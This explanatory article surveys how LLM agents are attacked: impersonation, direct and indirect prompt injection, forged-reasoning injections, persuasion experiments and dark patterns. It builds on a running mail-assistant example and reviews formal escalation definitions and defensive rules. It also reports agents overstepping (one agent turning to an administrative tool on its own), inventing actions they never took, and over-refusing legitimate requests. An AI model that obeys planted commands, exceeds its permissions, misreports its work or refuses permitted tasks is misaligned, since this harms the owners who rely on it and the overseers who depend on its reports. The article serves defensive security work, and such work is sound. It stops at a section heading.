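# How attackers push LLM agents beyond their intended capabilities, and what limits them

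## What an agent is meant to do, what it can do, and the three routes between them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a system that runs such a model in a loop and turns part of its output into actions, such as opening web pages, editing files, sending mail or making payments. To be useful, an agent needs access to its owner's accounts and data, which attracts attackers. Some try to persuade the agent, for instance by posing as its owner. Security specialists call this social engineering, a term first used for attacks on people. Others use prompt injection, which means planting commands in the text the model receives. Still others exploit ordinary flaws in the software around the model. Any of these routes can lead to capability escalation, in which an attacker gets the agent to act beyond its intended capabilities. Intended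 capabilities are the actions the owner wants from the agent for the current task.

Suppose the owner of a small firm has connected a mail assistant to her work mailbox, where it can read, search and send messages in her name. She asks it only to summarise her inbox, but the mail server would also let it email every customer she has.

### Inside an agent

The model alone could not open a message. It is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls, and it outputs only text. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model does the reasoning and the harness does the rest. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components. Planning, memory, tools and standing instructions determine what the agent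 can do, while the permission rules and the sandbox determine what it is allowed to do. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. The remaining two components check the agent's work and keep the run going.

When the owner asks for her summary, the harness assembles an input: the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, any notes from earlier sessions, and her request. The model responds with text that includes a tool call, which names a tool, say "read", and supplies details, such as today's date, in a fixed format. The harness checks the call against the permission rules and carries it out with the owner's credential, a stored password or access token. It then adds the result, here the full text of the morning's mail, to the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives an answer with no tool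 call.

The mail server checks only the credential, so a message passes whether the owner or a stranger wanted it sent.

A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. In a worked example from OpenAI's (2025) guide to its gpt-oss models, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The software joins the system message, the developer's instructions, the list of available functions, the question, the model's own reasoning, its tool call and the returned weather data into a single sequence. Special markers show where each message starts and which of five roles it has. When messages conflict, the order of authority is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Incoming mail reaches the mail assistant as a tool result, so a stranger's message ought to carry the least authority.

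However, the model learned that order in training, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. In SQL injection, text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent this with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database engine never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever close this gap completely. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse".

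*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what happens inside the model. The researchers built classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical web text inside different role markers, so that only the markers could make a difference, and then applied them to a short conversation about gardening. For passages from the model's own reasoning, the classifiers put the average probability that the model treated them as reasoning at 85%. The figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation marked as user text, so the style of a passage outweighed its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they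 found the most.

### What "capability" can mean

An agent's "intended capabilities" are only those its task needs. In writing about AI, "capability" usually means skill, such as whether a model can draft a persuasive letter or find a bug, but it can also mean what a deployment permits. The mail assistant has the skill to write a convincing invoice and permission to read and send mail, but the morning's task only requires it to read mail.

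Skill is not purely a matter of the model, since the harness affects how much of it comes through. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 coding tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. But none of the three routes makes the model any cleverer. (Attackers who can tamper with a model's training data or its parameters form a separate category in the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute.)

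What a deployment permits depends on two layers that can fail separately. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the permission rules determine which actions inside it need approval. An agent can delete the wrong files even when its sandbox works, and Gertler and colleagues point out that no approval rule can contain a process that has already escaped its sandbox. They also distinguish both layers from standing instructions, which people easily mistake for permissions. An instruction telling the mail assistant never to send anything without asking is only text in the model's input, whereas a permission rule makes the harness block the send tool until the owner clicks a button.

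An attacker can therefore gain in two ways. In misused authority, the agent uses a permission it already holds for something outside its task. In added authority, the agent or the attacker gains a new permission. Traditional computer security has mostly focused on added authority. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the textbook cases of privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user of a Unix machine exploits a bug to reach another user's files or become administrator. For agents, the paper defines privilege escalation much more broadly, as any action beyond the least privilege that the user's task requires.

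Misused authority is harder to spot. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes escalation that exploits no software flaw and uses only tool calls the agent is authorised to make. The mail assistant is allowed to open contracts and send mail, but its owner never asked it to mail a contract to a stranger. A harness that checks each tool call separately will let this through.

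### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Both problems are much older than language models. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, when many people stored their information on one shared computer. They argued that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. In one of their examples, an airline clerk who books seats needs to make and cancel reservations, but the airline may well want to withhold the power to print the passenger list. They wanted chiefly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but also to guard against deliberate misuse.

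Agents as commonly built do not meet this standard. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent by default acts as a single principal (the entity to which a system grants permissions) with full access to all its tools and data. It can call any tool at any time, even when an attacker may be steering it. The mail assistant does not need the send tool while it summarises, but it has access to the tool whatever its owner asks for, because she set its permissions once for both summaries and replies.

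The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a mishap about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the company's billing information.

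According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held some authority from the user who ran it and some from its own licence, with no way to indicate which applied to a given file. Tymshare added a function for switching between the two, but then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy concluded that systems should rely on "capabilities" in another sense of the word: tokens that each identify a file and authorise its use. A user who can give the compiler only tokens for files he may write to cannot direct it to write to the billing file.

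The mail assistant is in the compiler's position because it acts with the owner's credential on text that partly comes from strangers. Programmers could repair the compiler by stating whose authority each write operation should use, but an ordinary agent has no record of which sentence of the input led to which tool call. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the consequences. David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Under that rule, the mail assistant would lose the send tool as soon as it opened a stranger's message. It then could not answer the message unaided, which is presumably one of the things the owner wants it to do.

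### Three routes into one mailbox

Suppose the owner can also text her assistant when she is travelling. A stranger texts that number, poses as her and asks for a copy of a customer's contract. If the assistant sends it, this is misuse, because the assistant has used its existing authority for the wrong person. The software has run as designed, and the stranger has not had to override anyone's instructions, since the assistant is supposed to do what its owner asks. The harness had left the model to check who was asking, and that check failed.

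On the second route, the stranger sends the owner an ordinary-looking email containing a command for any AI system that processes it, and never addresses the assistant as a user. When she asks for her summary, the harness fetches the email, and the command enters the model's input together with her request. If the assistant then forwards her correspondence, it again misuses authority, because it could already send mail. NIST classes this as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls an outside resource, such as a document or web page, that the system takes in while it runs. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and adds instructions that override more trusted ones from the developer, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules.

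Persuasion and injection overlap, because an attacker can also write a planted command as if it came from the owner or cite an emergency in it. Xu and colleagues still treat them separately. They attribute indirect injection primarily to the missing boundary between instructions and data, and place social engineering among the threats that arise from an agent's dealings with others. The distinction matters in practice because perfectly separating instructions from data would protect the mail assistant from the planted command, but not from an impostor on a channel where the assistant is meant to take instructions.

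The third route is through the harness. Suppose the assistant's settings page doesn't check who is making a change. An outsider who finds the page could turn off the rule that the owner must approve outgoing mail, or connect the agent to the owner's file store as well. Either change gives the agent a permission it lacked before, so this is added authority. The model plays no part in this attack, so preventing it requires fixing the software rather than training the model.

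Flaws of this kind usually receive a CVE number once they become public. The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, which lets security staff in different organisations confirm that they are discussing the same problem. Some of the most serious flaws in the catalogue allow remote code execution, where an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. On the machine that hosts the mail assistant, such code might reach the stored credential, and the attacker could then access the mailbox without the agent.

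Deception, like a software flaw, can give an agent new authority, as well as lead it to misuse the authority it already has. If the mail assistant had a tool for editing its own settings, an impostor or a planted command could lead it to widen its own permissions. This is plausible, since Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and configuration. Agents that overstep with no attacker involved are a different problem. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), for example, an agent switched to an administrative tool when a routine student enrolment hit a temporary fault.

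### Attack success rates

Researchers usually measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as success. Ye and colleagues report rates for two kinds of success. Their chat experiment tested whether a model would comply with 313 harmful requests, and involved no tools or access to anyone's account. In their agent experiment, they gave a model access to a command line and a file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page containing a planted command. They counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to an outside server.

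In 100 such attacks, standard injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. The researchers then kept the models, task and secret file the same but added forged reasoning to the command, which the models treated as their own. The success rates rose to between 56% and 70%. A low rate therefore describes a particular attack on a particular system, and can be a poor guide to what a better attack would achieve. This is why researchers give special weight to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

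## Formal models of escalation and what they leave out

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues turned the principle of least privilege into a test for each step an agent takes. Their model contains agents, tools, users and databases, and two kinds of event. In the first, an agent receives text from a user's query, a tool's result or a database passage. In the second, an agent calls a tool or sends a message to another agent. A round starts with a query q and ends when no agent has anything left to call.

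Each query q has a minimal set of actions, T_q, that is enough to fulfil it. Any action τ ∉ T_q that the agent takes during the round is a privilege escalation. An action includes its details, so using the right tool with the wrong recipient is also a privilege escalation.

When the owner of the mail assistant asks for a summary of this morning's mail, T_q contains a call to list the messages and a call to open each one. Sending anything is an escalation, even though the mail server would allow it. If she asks the assistant to send a customer his contract, T_q gains one send call with that customer's address and that file, so the same call with a stranger's address is still an escalation.

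In a smart-home test by Ji and colleagues, the owner asked an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to that message. The agent called the right two tools in the right order, but it used the attacker's ID and gave the attacker access.

The model also yields a list of attack routes, because an attacker has to work through one of its five types of event.

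| Event in the model | Attack vector | Example with the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A user sends a query | Direct prompt injection by a malicious user | An employee who may use the assistant adds commands that override the owner's rules |
| A tool returns a result | Indirect prompt injection | A stranger's email contains a command |
| A database returns a passage | Poisoning of the database | A stranger gets a doctored document into the archive that the assistant searches |
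| One agent sends another a message | Confused deputy | A calendar agent, which cannot send mail, has the assistant send it |
| An agent calls a tool | Unauthorised action by an untrusted agent | An add-on agent with hidden instructions from its maker sends mail itself |

### Problems with the definition

This test requires knowing T_q, which the model assumes comes from an oracle, an imaginary source that always has the right answer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that real systems often do not have this set in advance. The owner's request rarely determines it. The messages the assistant has to open depend on what has arrived, and an owner who asks it to sort out a problem with a contract may not know what that will take. There can also be several equally short ways to do a job. SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built on the definition, checks the flow of information between labelled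 tools against written rules instead of computing T_q.

A more serious gap is that T_q depends on the query and not on who sent it. The stranger who texts the assistant poses as its owner and asks for a customer's contract. If the harness accepts that text as the query, then fetching and sending the contract are exactly the actions it requires, so they don't count as escalation under the definition. Ji and colleagues do include malicious users, but they tested that vector by attaching the attacker's command to a harmless request from the owner, so they could still compare the command with a genuine intention, which is absent in pure impersonation.

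In other cases the definition is too broad. It doesn't account for harm, so an assistant that opens yesterday's mail to understand today's has escalated just as much as one that mails a contract to a stranger. Ji and colleagues accept that unneeded actions an agent takes on its own count as escalation, but they exclude these cases by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them. The agent in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* did not fit that assumption, because it turned to an administrative tool after a temporary fault.

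The model also assumes that all tools come from a trusted supplier and that the attacker cannot interfere with the running program, which excludes all software flaws. For example, if an outsider changes the mail assistant's permissions through an unprotected settings page, no agent has taken an action that could be tested against T_q.

Some attacks combine a deceived model with flawed software. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) concerns flaws that let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, and cites several studies in which text from a language model triggered them. Suppose the assistant's search tool pastes the model's search phrase straight into a database command. A planted instruction could then lead the model to supply a phrase that the database executes. T_q would exclude that phrase, but Ji and colleagues' framework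 cannot represent the damage, because its tools only return results.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) replaces the oracle with a comparison between the real agent and an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same permission checks, but the reference agent never obeys anything in untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if any two values of the user's data that an attacker can use it to tell apart could also be told apart through some message to the reference agent.

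Suppose the owner has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger who does not want a meeting plants a command to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. This is an escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition. It is not a leak under Dongol's definition, because an honest meeting request would have obtained the same calendar. If the command also extracts a password reset code, Dongol's definition counts that as a leak, because no meeting request would have obtained the code.

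Dongol points out an odd consequence of this approach. If an agent's normal task is to tell strangers whether they have guessed a secret correctly, the agent still counts as secure when an attack extracts the entire secret, because a well-chosen guess could already distinguish any two secrets.

In return, the comparison allows proofs that a computer can check. Dongol proved that an agent is secure in this sense if it permanently loses every tool that a planted command could call as soon as it reads untrusted content. This resembles the rule that David C passed on, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted command triggers a single call and that the attacker cannot time the agent's replies. It does not show that the agent remains useful, since an agent that refuses every call would also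 count as secure.

Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, such as emptying a mailbox. Dongol also excludes groups of agents and tampered tools. The greatest restriction is that the agent must have a plan before it reads anything untrusted. The mail assistant has no such plan, because its model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one.

### Rules about dangerous combinations

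Developers who cannot write down T_q can still ask which combinations of access would make serious harm possible. The oldest method, taint analysis, follows untrusted data through a program. Compiler researchers have studied it since the 1970s, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Each value carries a label recording its origin, and a violation occurs if an untrusted value reaches a privileged operation without first passing through a cleaning step.

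OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies a version of this, called source-sink analysis, to agents. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. Course slides from UT Austin give emails, web pages and proposed code changes as examples of sources, and the command line, files and network access as examples of sinks.

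For the mail assistant, incoming mail is a source and the send tool is a sink. A strict ban on the combination would prevent it from replying to a stranger on its own. OpenAI's stated goal is more modest, that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information should not happen silently or without safeguards. When ChatGPT detects that a link would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

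The analysis depends on somebody recognising every sink, including ones few people would think of, such as the assistant's summary. A planted command could make the assistant report in its summary that a business partner has approved an invoice, and the owner might then pay it herself.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a narrower rule that ordinary users can apply, which is to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. The mail assistant does, because its mailbox provides the first two and its send tool provides the third. The owner could let it summarise her mail without the send tool, provided it has no other way to send data out. That condition is hard to meet, because a tool that loads an image from a web address or offers the user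 a link to click can also carry data to an attacker.

Willison's rule covers only data theft. If the owner replaced the send tool with a delete tool and blocked every other way for data to leave, the trifecta would no longer apply, but a stranger's email could still get the assistant to empty her mailbox.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's rule, covers that case. It applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

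- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Deleting mail changes state, so the assistant with the delete tool has all three properties, and Meta would require a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta gives a similar example, Email-Bot. The developer can remove A (untrusted input) by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or B (private data) by running it in a test environment without sensitive data. To restrict C (outside effects), the developer can limit new mail to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent may also switch between configurations during a session if the switch breaks the path from untrusted input through private data to an outside effect.

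Willison soon found a gap in this rule as well, objecting in his November 2025 post *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input and the power to change state can cause harm even without private data. Suppose the owner moves her assistant to a public enquiries address with no customer records and lets it update the opening hours on her website. The assistant has only A and C, but a stranger's email could make it announce that the firm has closed. Willison conceded that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

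Meta acknowledges some of the rule's limits. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and the rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answers, such as the false report about the invoice. It also does not replace least privilege, because an agent with only two of the properties may still have far more access than its task needs.

All of these rules can be applied before any attack happens, which is an advantage over T_q. But they rely on the developer to classify each channel correctly. The impostor's text message arrives on a channel meant for the owner, so a developer might well classify that channel as trusted. The rules are also based on the agent's existing permissions, but a software flaw can add new ones.

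### Instructions and data

Willison and Meta both assume that a model will sometimes follow instructions in the text it reads. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence for this in *Not what you've signed up for*, where they used indirect prompt injection to compromise real applications built on language models.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content. David C accepts the resemblance but thinks the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection appeared in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and is now rare on websites because a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Language models have no equivalent of the queries that keep commands and data apart, and David C worries that organisations will build these models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection, then suffer a similar wave of breaches.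 Willison does not claim that a complete fix exists either, so they disagree much more about the analogy than about the risk.

Developers try to compensate for the missing separation by training models to give system messages the most authority and tool output the least. This depends on content being labeled correctly. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that content can gain authority when a harness rebuilds the model's input without recording where the content came from.

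A model that never mistook data for an instruction could still be misled. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model may mistake an attacker's text for some other part of its input. If the mail assistant is looking for a customer's new address, a false address in a stranger's email may mislead it even if the email contains no command.

### Impossibility proofs and real agents

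Several papers from 2026 try to prove that the problem has no complete solution. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) considers systems that receive trusted and untrusted text in one stream of tokens and use only the text and the model's own computation to decide what counts as a command. It concludes that, in such systems, some text from an attacker will pass as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability.

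Bhattarai and Vu give only a sketch of a proof, and it comes close to restating the premise, since its main step is that attackers can use text to imitate any boundary a model learned from text. A "non-zero" success rate could mean one attempt in two or one in a billion, and they say that their theorem does not imply that every deployment will be compromised. They argue that training alone cannot provide a guarantee, which requires a trusted component outside the model to attach origin tags that no text can forge.

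Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a more detailed argument. They start with how well any method could recover a text's origin from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they do not overlap at all, so the error can reach zero only when there is no overlap.

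A token such as "send" has the same initial representation in the owner's request as in a stranger's email, so the two sources always overlap at the level of individual tokens. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts, depending on the model family, also occurred in a sample of user messages. But a model's later layers take context into account and might in principle represent the same token differently depending on its source. The researchers assume that the overlap persists in those layers, and they support this assumption with measurements on one small model.

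Pant and colleagues next argue that good behaviour on training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on other inputs, because the same message can be phrased or encoded in countless ways and training can cover only finitely many. They conclude that perfect prevention is impossible inside the model. But they have shown only that training cannot certify a model as safe, and an uncertified model might still behave correctly.

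The property they study also doesn't fit prompt injection well, because it requires a model to make the same decisions about tools and refusals whenever two untrusted texts mean the same thing. A mail assistant that sent the contract to every stranger who asked, however they phrased the request, would meet that requirement. In the researchers' small test, two models refused all five injected requests, although the injected text changed the length and tone of their answers.

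Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a wrapper that can rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. They give each prompt x a danger score f(x) and call the prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They assume that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it has no gaps. Under these assumptions, a series of safe prompts can converge on a prompt that scores exactly τ. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, the wrapper must leave that prompt unchanged too, so it reaches the model even though it does not count as safe.

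The researchers verified the proof in Lean, so the doubt is about its assumptions. Real prompts consist of separate tokens, and a filter can block one prompt while passing its nearest neighbour. Bhatt and colleagues say that their main theorem does not apply to such filters, or to training, output checks or human review. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a wrapper that makes everything safe must rewrite some different prompts identically. This is a mild restriction, since a mail filter does the same when it replaces two suspicious emails with the same warning.

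These results therefore cover only parts of a real agent. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which something outside the model, such as a harness with permission rules, decides whether a tool may run. If the rules block the send tool, the model cannot send a message through it, however confused it is. But if the rules allow the assistant to send freely, the model decides whether to send, and the limits on what it can guarantee apply again. How often it will choose wrongly is a separate question. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which presents a related theorem about guardrails, notes that the result sets no minimum for the average error and doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

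Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on indirect injection, now questions whether separating instructions from data is the right goal. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, which sorting the text into instructions and data does not establish. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore real approvals.

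The proof takes two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a real approval and one with a forgery, so the agent must pay with the same probability p in both. It therefore pays the forged claim with probability p and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

This argument does not depend on tokens or how a model works, and would hold equally for a human assistant. It also covers the impostor, whom T_q misses. However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that such pairs of situations always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. If the mail assistant had to call the owner back on a known number before sending a contract, her answer would distinguish her own request from a stranger's, but the call would interrupt her.

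## Experiments in persuading agents

Only trials can show how often an impostor would get the contract out of the mail assistant. Much of the controlled evidence comes from chat models without tools, which researchers can question many thousands of times. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it for an insult and for instructions for making a restricted substance, both of which it normally refuses. They tested seven persuasion principles from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, by comparing a prompt that used each principle with a similar one that did not. Persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%.

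The same group then ran a larger trial on newer models that reason in text before they answer. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on requests for help making six regulated substances. They held 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and type of prompt, or 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% without a persuasion principle to 51.3% with one. It rose for all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

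| Principle | Cue in the prompt | 2025: insult, GPT-4o mini | 2026: regulated substances, three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert makes or backs the request | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already granted a milder request | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
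| Scarcity | Time is running out | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | Others are said to do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | The request comes from family, or someone like family | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* interprets the smaller average effect as a sign that newer models are harder to persuade. That may be right, but the second trial also left out the insult request, which was easier. Some effects were also much larger than the averages. For one steroid, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking in the prompt's short story changed from a stranger to a sister.

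Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot and chose substances that the models sometimes explained how to make and sometimes refused to, because persuasion can't show an effect on a request that always gets the same answer. The 35% figure is therefore not the rate at which these models normally explain how to make drugs. They also warn against reading the table as a ranking of principles, since so much depends on the wording. In the commitment condition, for example, the conversation already contained a full answer about a related substance, which the control lacked, and the model may simply have continued the pattern.

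### Why a chat reply is not an action

In these trials the user was entitled to talk to the model, and the developer objected to the content of the answer. The mail assistant's problem is nearly the reverse. A customer's contract is harmless, and sending it is correct if the owner asks, but the impostor isn't entitled to it. A model could refuse every request about drugs and still send the impostor the contract, because judging whether content is dangerous doesn't require knowing who is asking or what that person is allowed to have.

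*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates an agent's judgement about facts from its judgement about what its user has authorised. In the experiment, an agent agrees to help other agents prepare a short briefing, which its user has not approved for publication. A hostile agent then proposes releasing it anyway. The first agent requested the release in 26 of 60 cases when the hostile agent only made the proposal, and in 58 of 60 when the hostile agent also cited the earlier agreement as support for the release. The briefings were factually correct and properly supported in both conditions, so a test of the agent's answers alone would have found nothing wrong.

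Boots found no effect from claims of authority, but the test of permissions could not have shown an increase, because the agent requested the forbidden action in all 60 cases even without such a claim. All the results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional tasks. They show that an agent can get its facts right and still overstep its permissions, but the rates for larger models could be quite different.

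### Persuasive pages and manipulative interfaces

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how six models acting as web agents respond to persuasive messages in the pages they read. They copied six well-known sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and planted the messages in text that a site's users can edit, such as a profile or the address of a calendar event. The benchmark pairs 18 everyday tasks with 35 planted messages, for a total of 630 cases. Each message combines one of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with one of five known techniques for manipulating language models. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link that leads to the attacker's site.

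The agents clicked in 25% of the 3,780 runs. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 43%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was only 17%, but this may be because it often failed before it could click. It completed only 22% of the everyday tasks even without an attack.

Every message used a persuasion principle, so there is no baseline for measuring what persuasion added, but the principles can be compared with one another. Each appeared in 540 runs, and social proof succeeded in 32% of its runs while unity succeeded in 18%. The form of the bait mattered much more than the principle. In a controlled comparison on the Gmail copy, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked 46% of the time when the message had a button and 6% when it had a link. Small wording changes also mattered. When Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to a fifth of each message to mention the user's actual task, successes on one calendar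 task rose from 7 to 39 out of 210.

Korgul and colleagues count clicks, although a click alone steals nothing, because the attacker then controls everything the agent reads next. They did not measure how often an agent would go on to hand over a password.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tests agents against dark patterns, a form of manipulation that many lawful businesses use. These are interface designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a checkout page with expensive delivery already selected. An agent that leaves that option selected misuses its authority by spending its owner's money on something she never asked for. The benchmark has 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Six agents fell for the patterns in 60% to 79% of attempts on the generated sites and 55% to 71% on the real ones, compared with 31% and 33% for 200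 human participants. Neither group was warned. When the researchers removed the patterns from the generated sites, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never produced the unwanted result, so the patterns were clearly the cause.

Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash use 16,384 tokens of reasoning instead of 256, the success rate of the dark patterns rose from 38% to 71%. In their example, a model with few reasoning tokens dismissed a pop-up as marketing, but with more tokens it returned to the pop-up and treated it as a hint that the product was good.

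A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that a more capable agent gets further through the website and so has more chances to fall for the pattern. With the small allowance, at least 46% of attempts ended with the agent neither completing the task nor falling for the pattern, compared with at most 29% with the large one. Extra reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3.

Warnings helped only somewhat. Cuvin and colleagues put definitions and examples of dark patterns into the agents' instructions, which reduced the patterns' success by 12% on average. A second model that pointed out the suspicious element reduced it by 29%. Some agents identified the trick but still fell for it because of a reasoning error, such as losing track of a double negative in a question about sharing personal data.

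### Simulated scams

Unlike a web page, a swindler can change approach when the agent hesitates. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of simulated bank accounts, messages and passwords, and had another model, GPT-5.4, try to defraud them in conversation. The attacker could only send messages from outside, posing for example as a relative or a colleague. Anti-fraud specialists helped design the 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away credentials.

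Attackers got money or secrets out of every model. On the Chinese tasks, their success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. On the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The order of the models changed with the language, so a single score for how easily a model is persuaded would mean little. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18% in Chinese to 43% in English, while the rate against Gemini 3.1 fell from 53% to 39%.

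Many scams began with a small payment and worked up to large ones. The agents tended to judge each request separately and did not consider the running total.

At the two easier levels, the agent could call the supposed relative, who would truthfully deny the story. Across the 11 models, agents checked only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, 31.6%, and still fell for 75% of the scams. GPT-5.4 did well partly because it was so cautious that it also refused 45% of legitimate requests in a separate test.

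Attack success rose sharply at the third level, where nobody was available to confirm the attacker's story. He and colleagues infer that the chance to check is the agents' main defence, but this is hard to reconcile with how rarely the agents checked. The attacker also knew much more about the victim at that level, including medical records and past payments, so some of the rise probably comes from more convincing lies.

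The agents' own accounts were unreliable as well, so anyone who scored these agents by reading their messages would overrate them. Over the 160 Chinese tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 195 actions that it had not taken. In one kind of failure, an agent said it had called the police when it had called no tool. Extra safety instructions cut the success rate against GLM-5 from 62% to 37%, but its invented actions rose from 187 to 221.

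### Agents of Chaos

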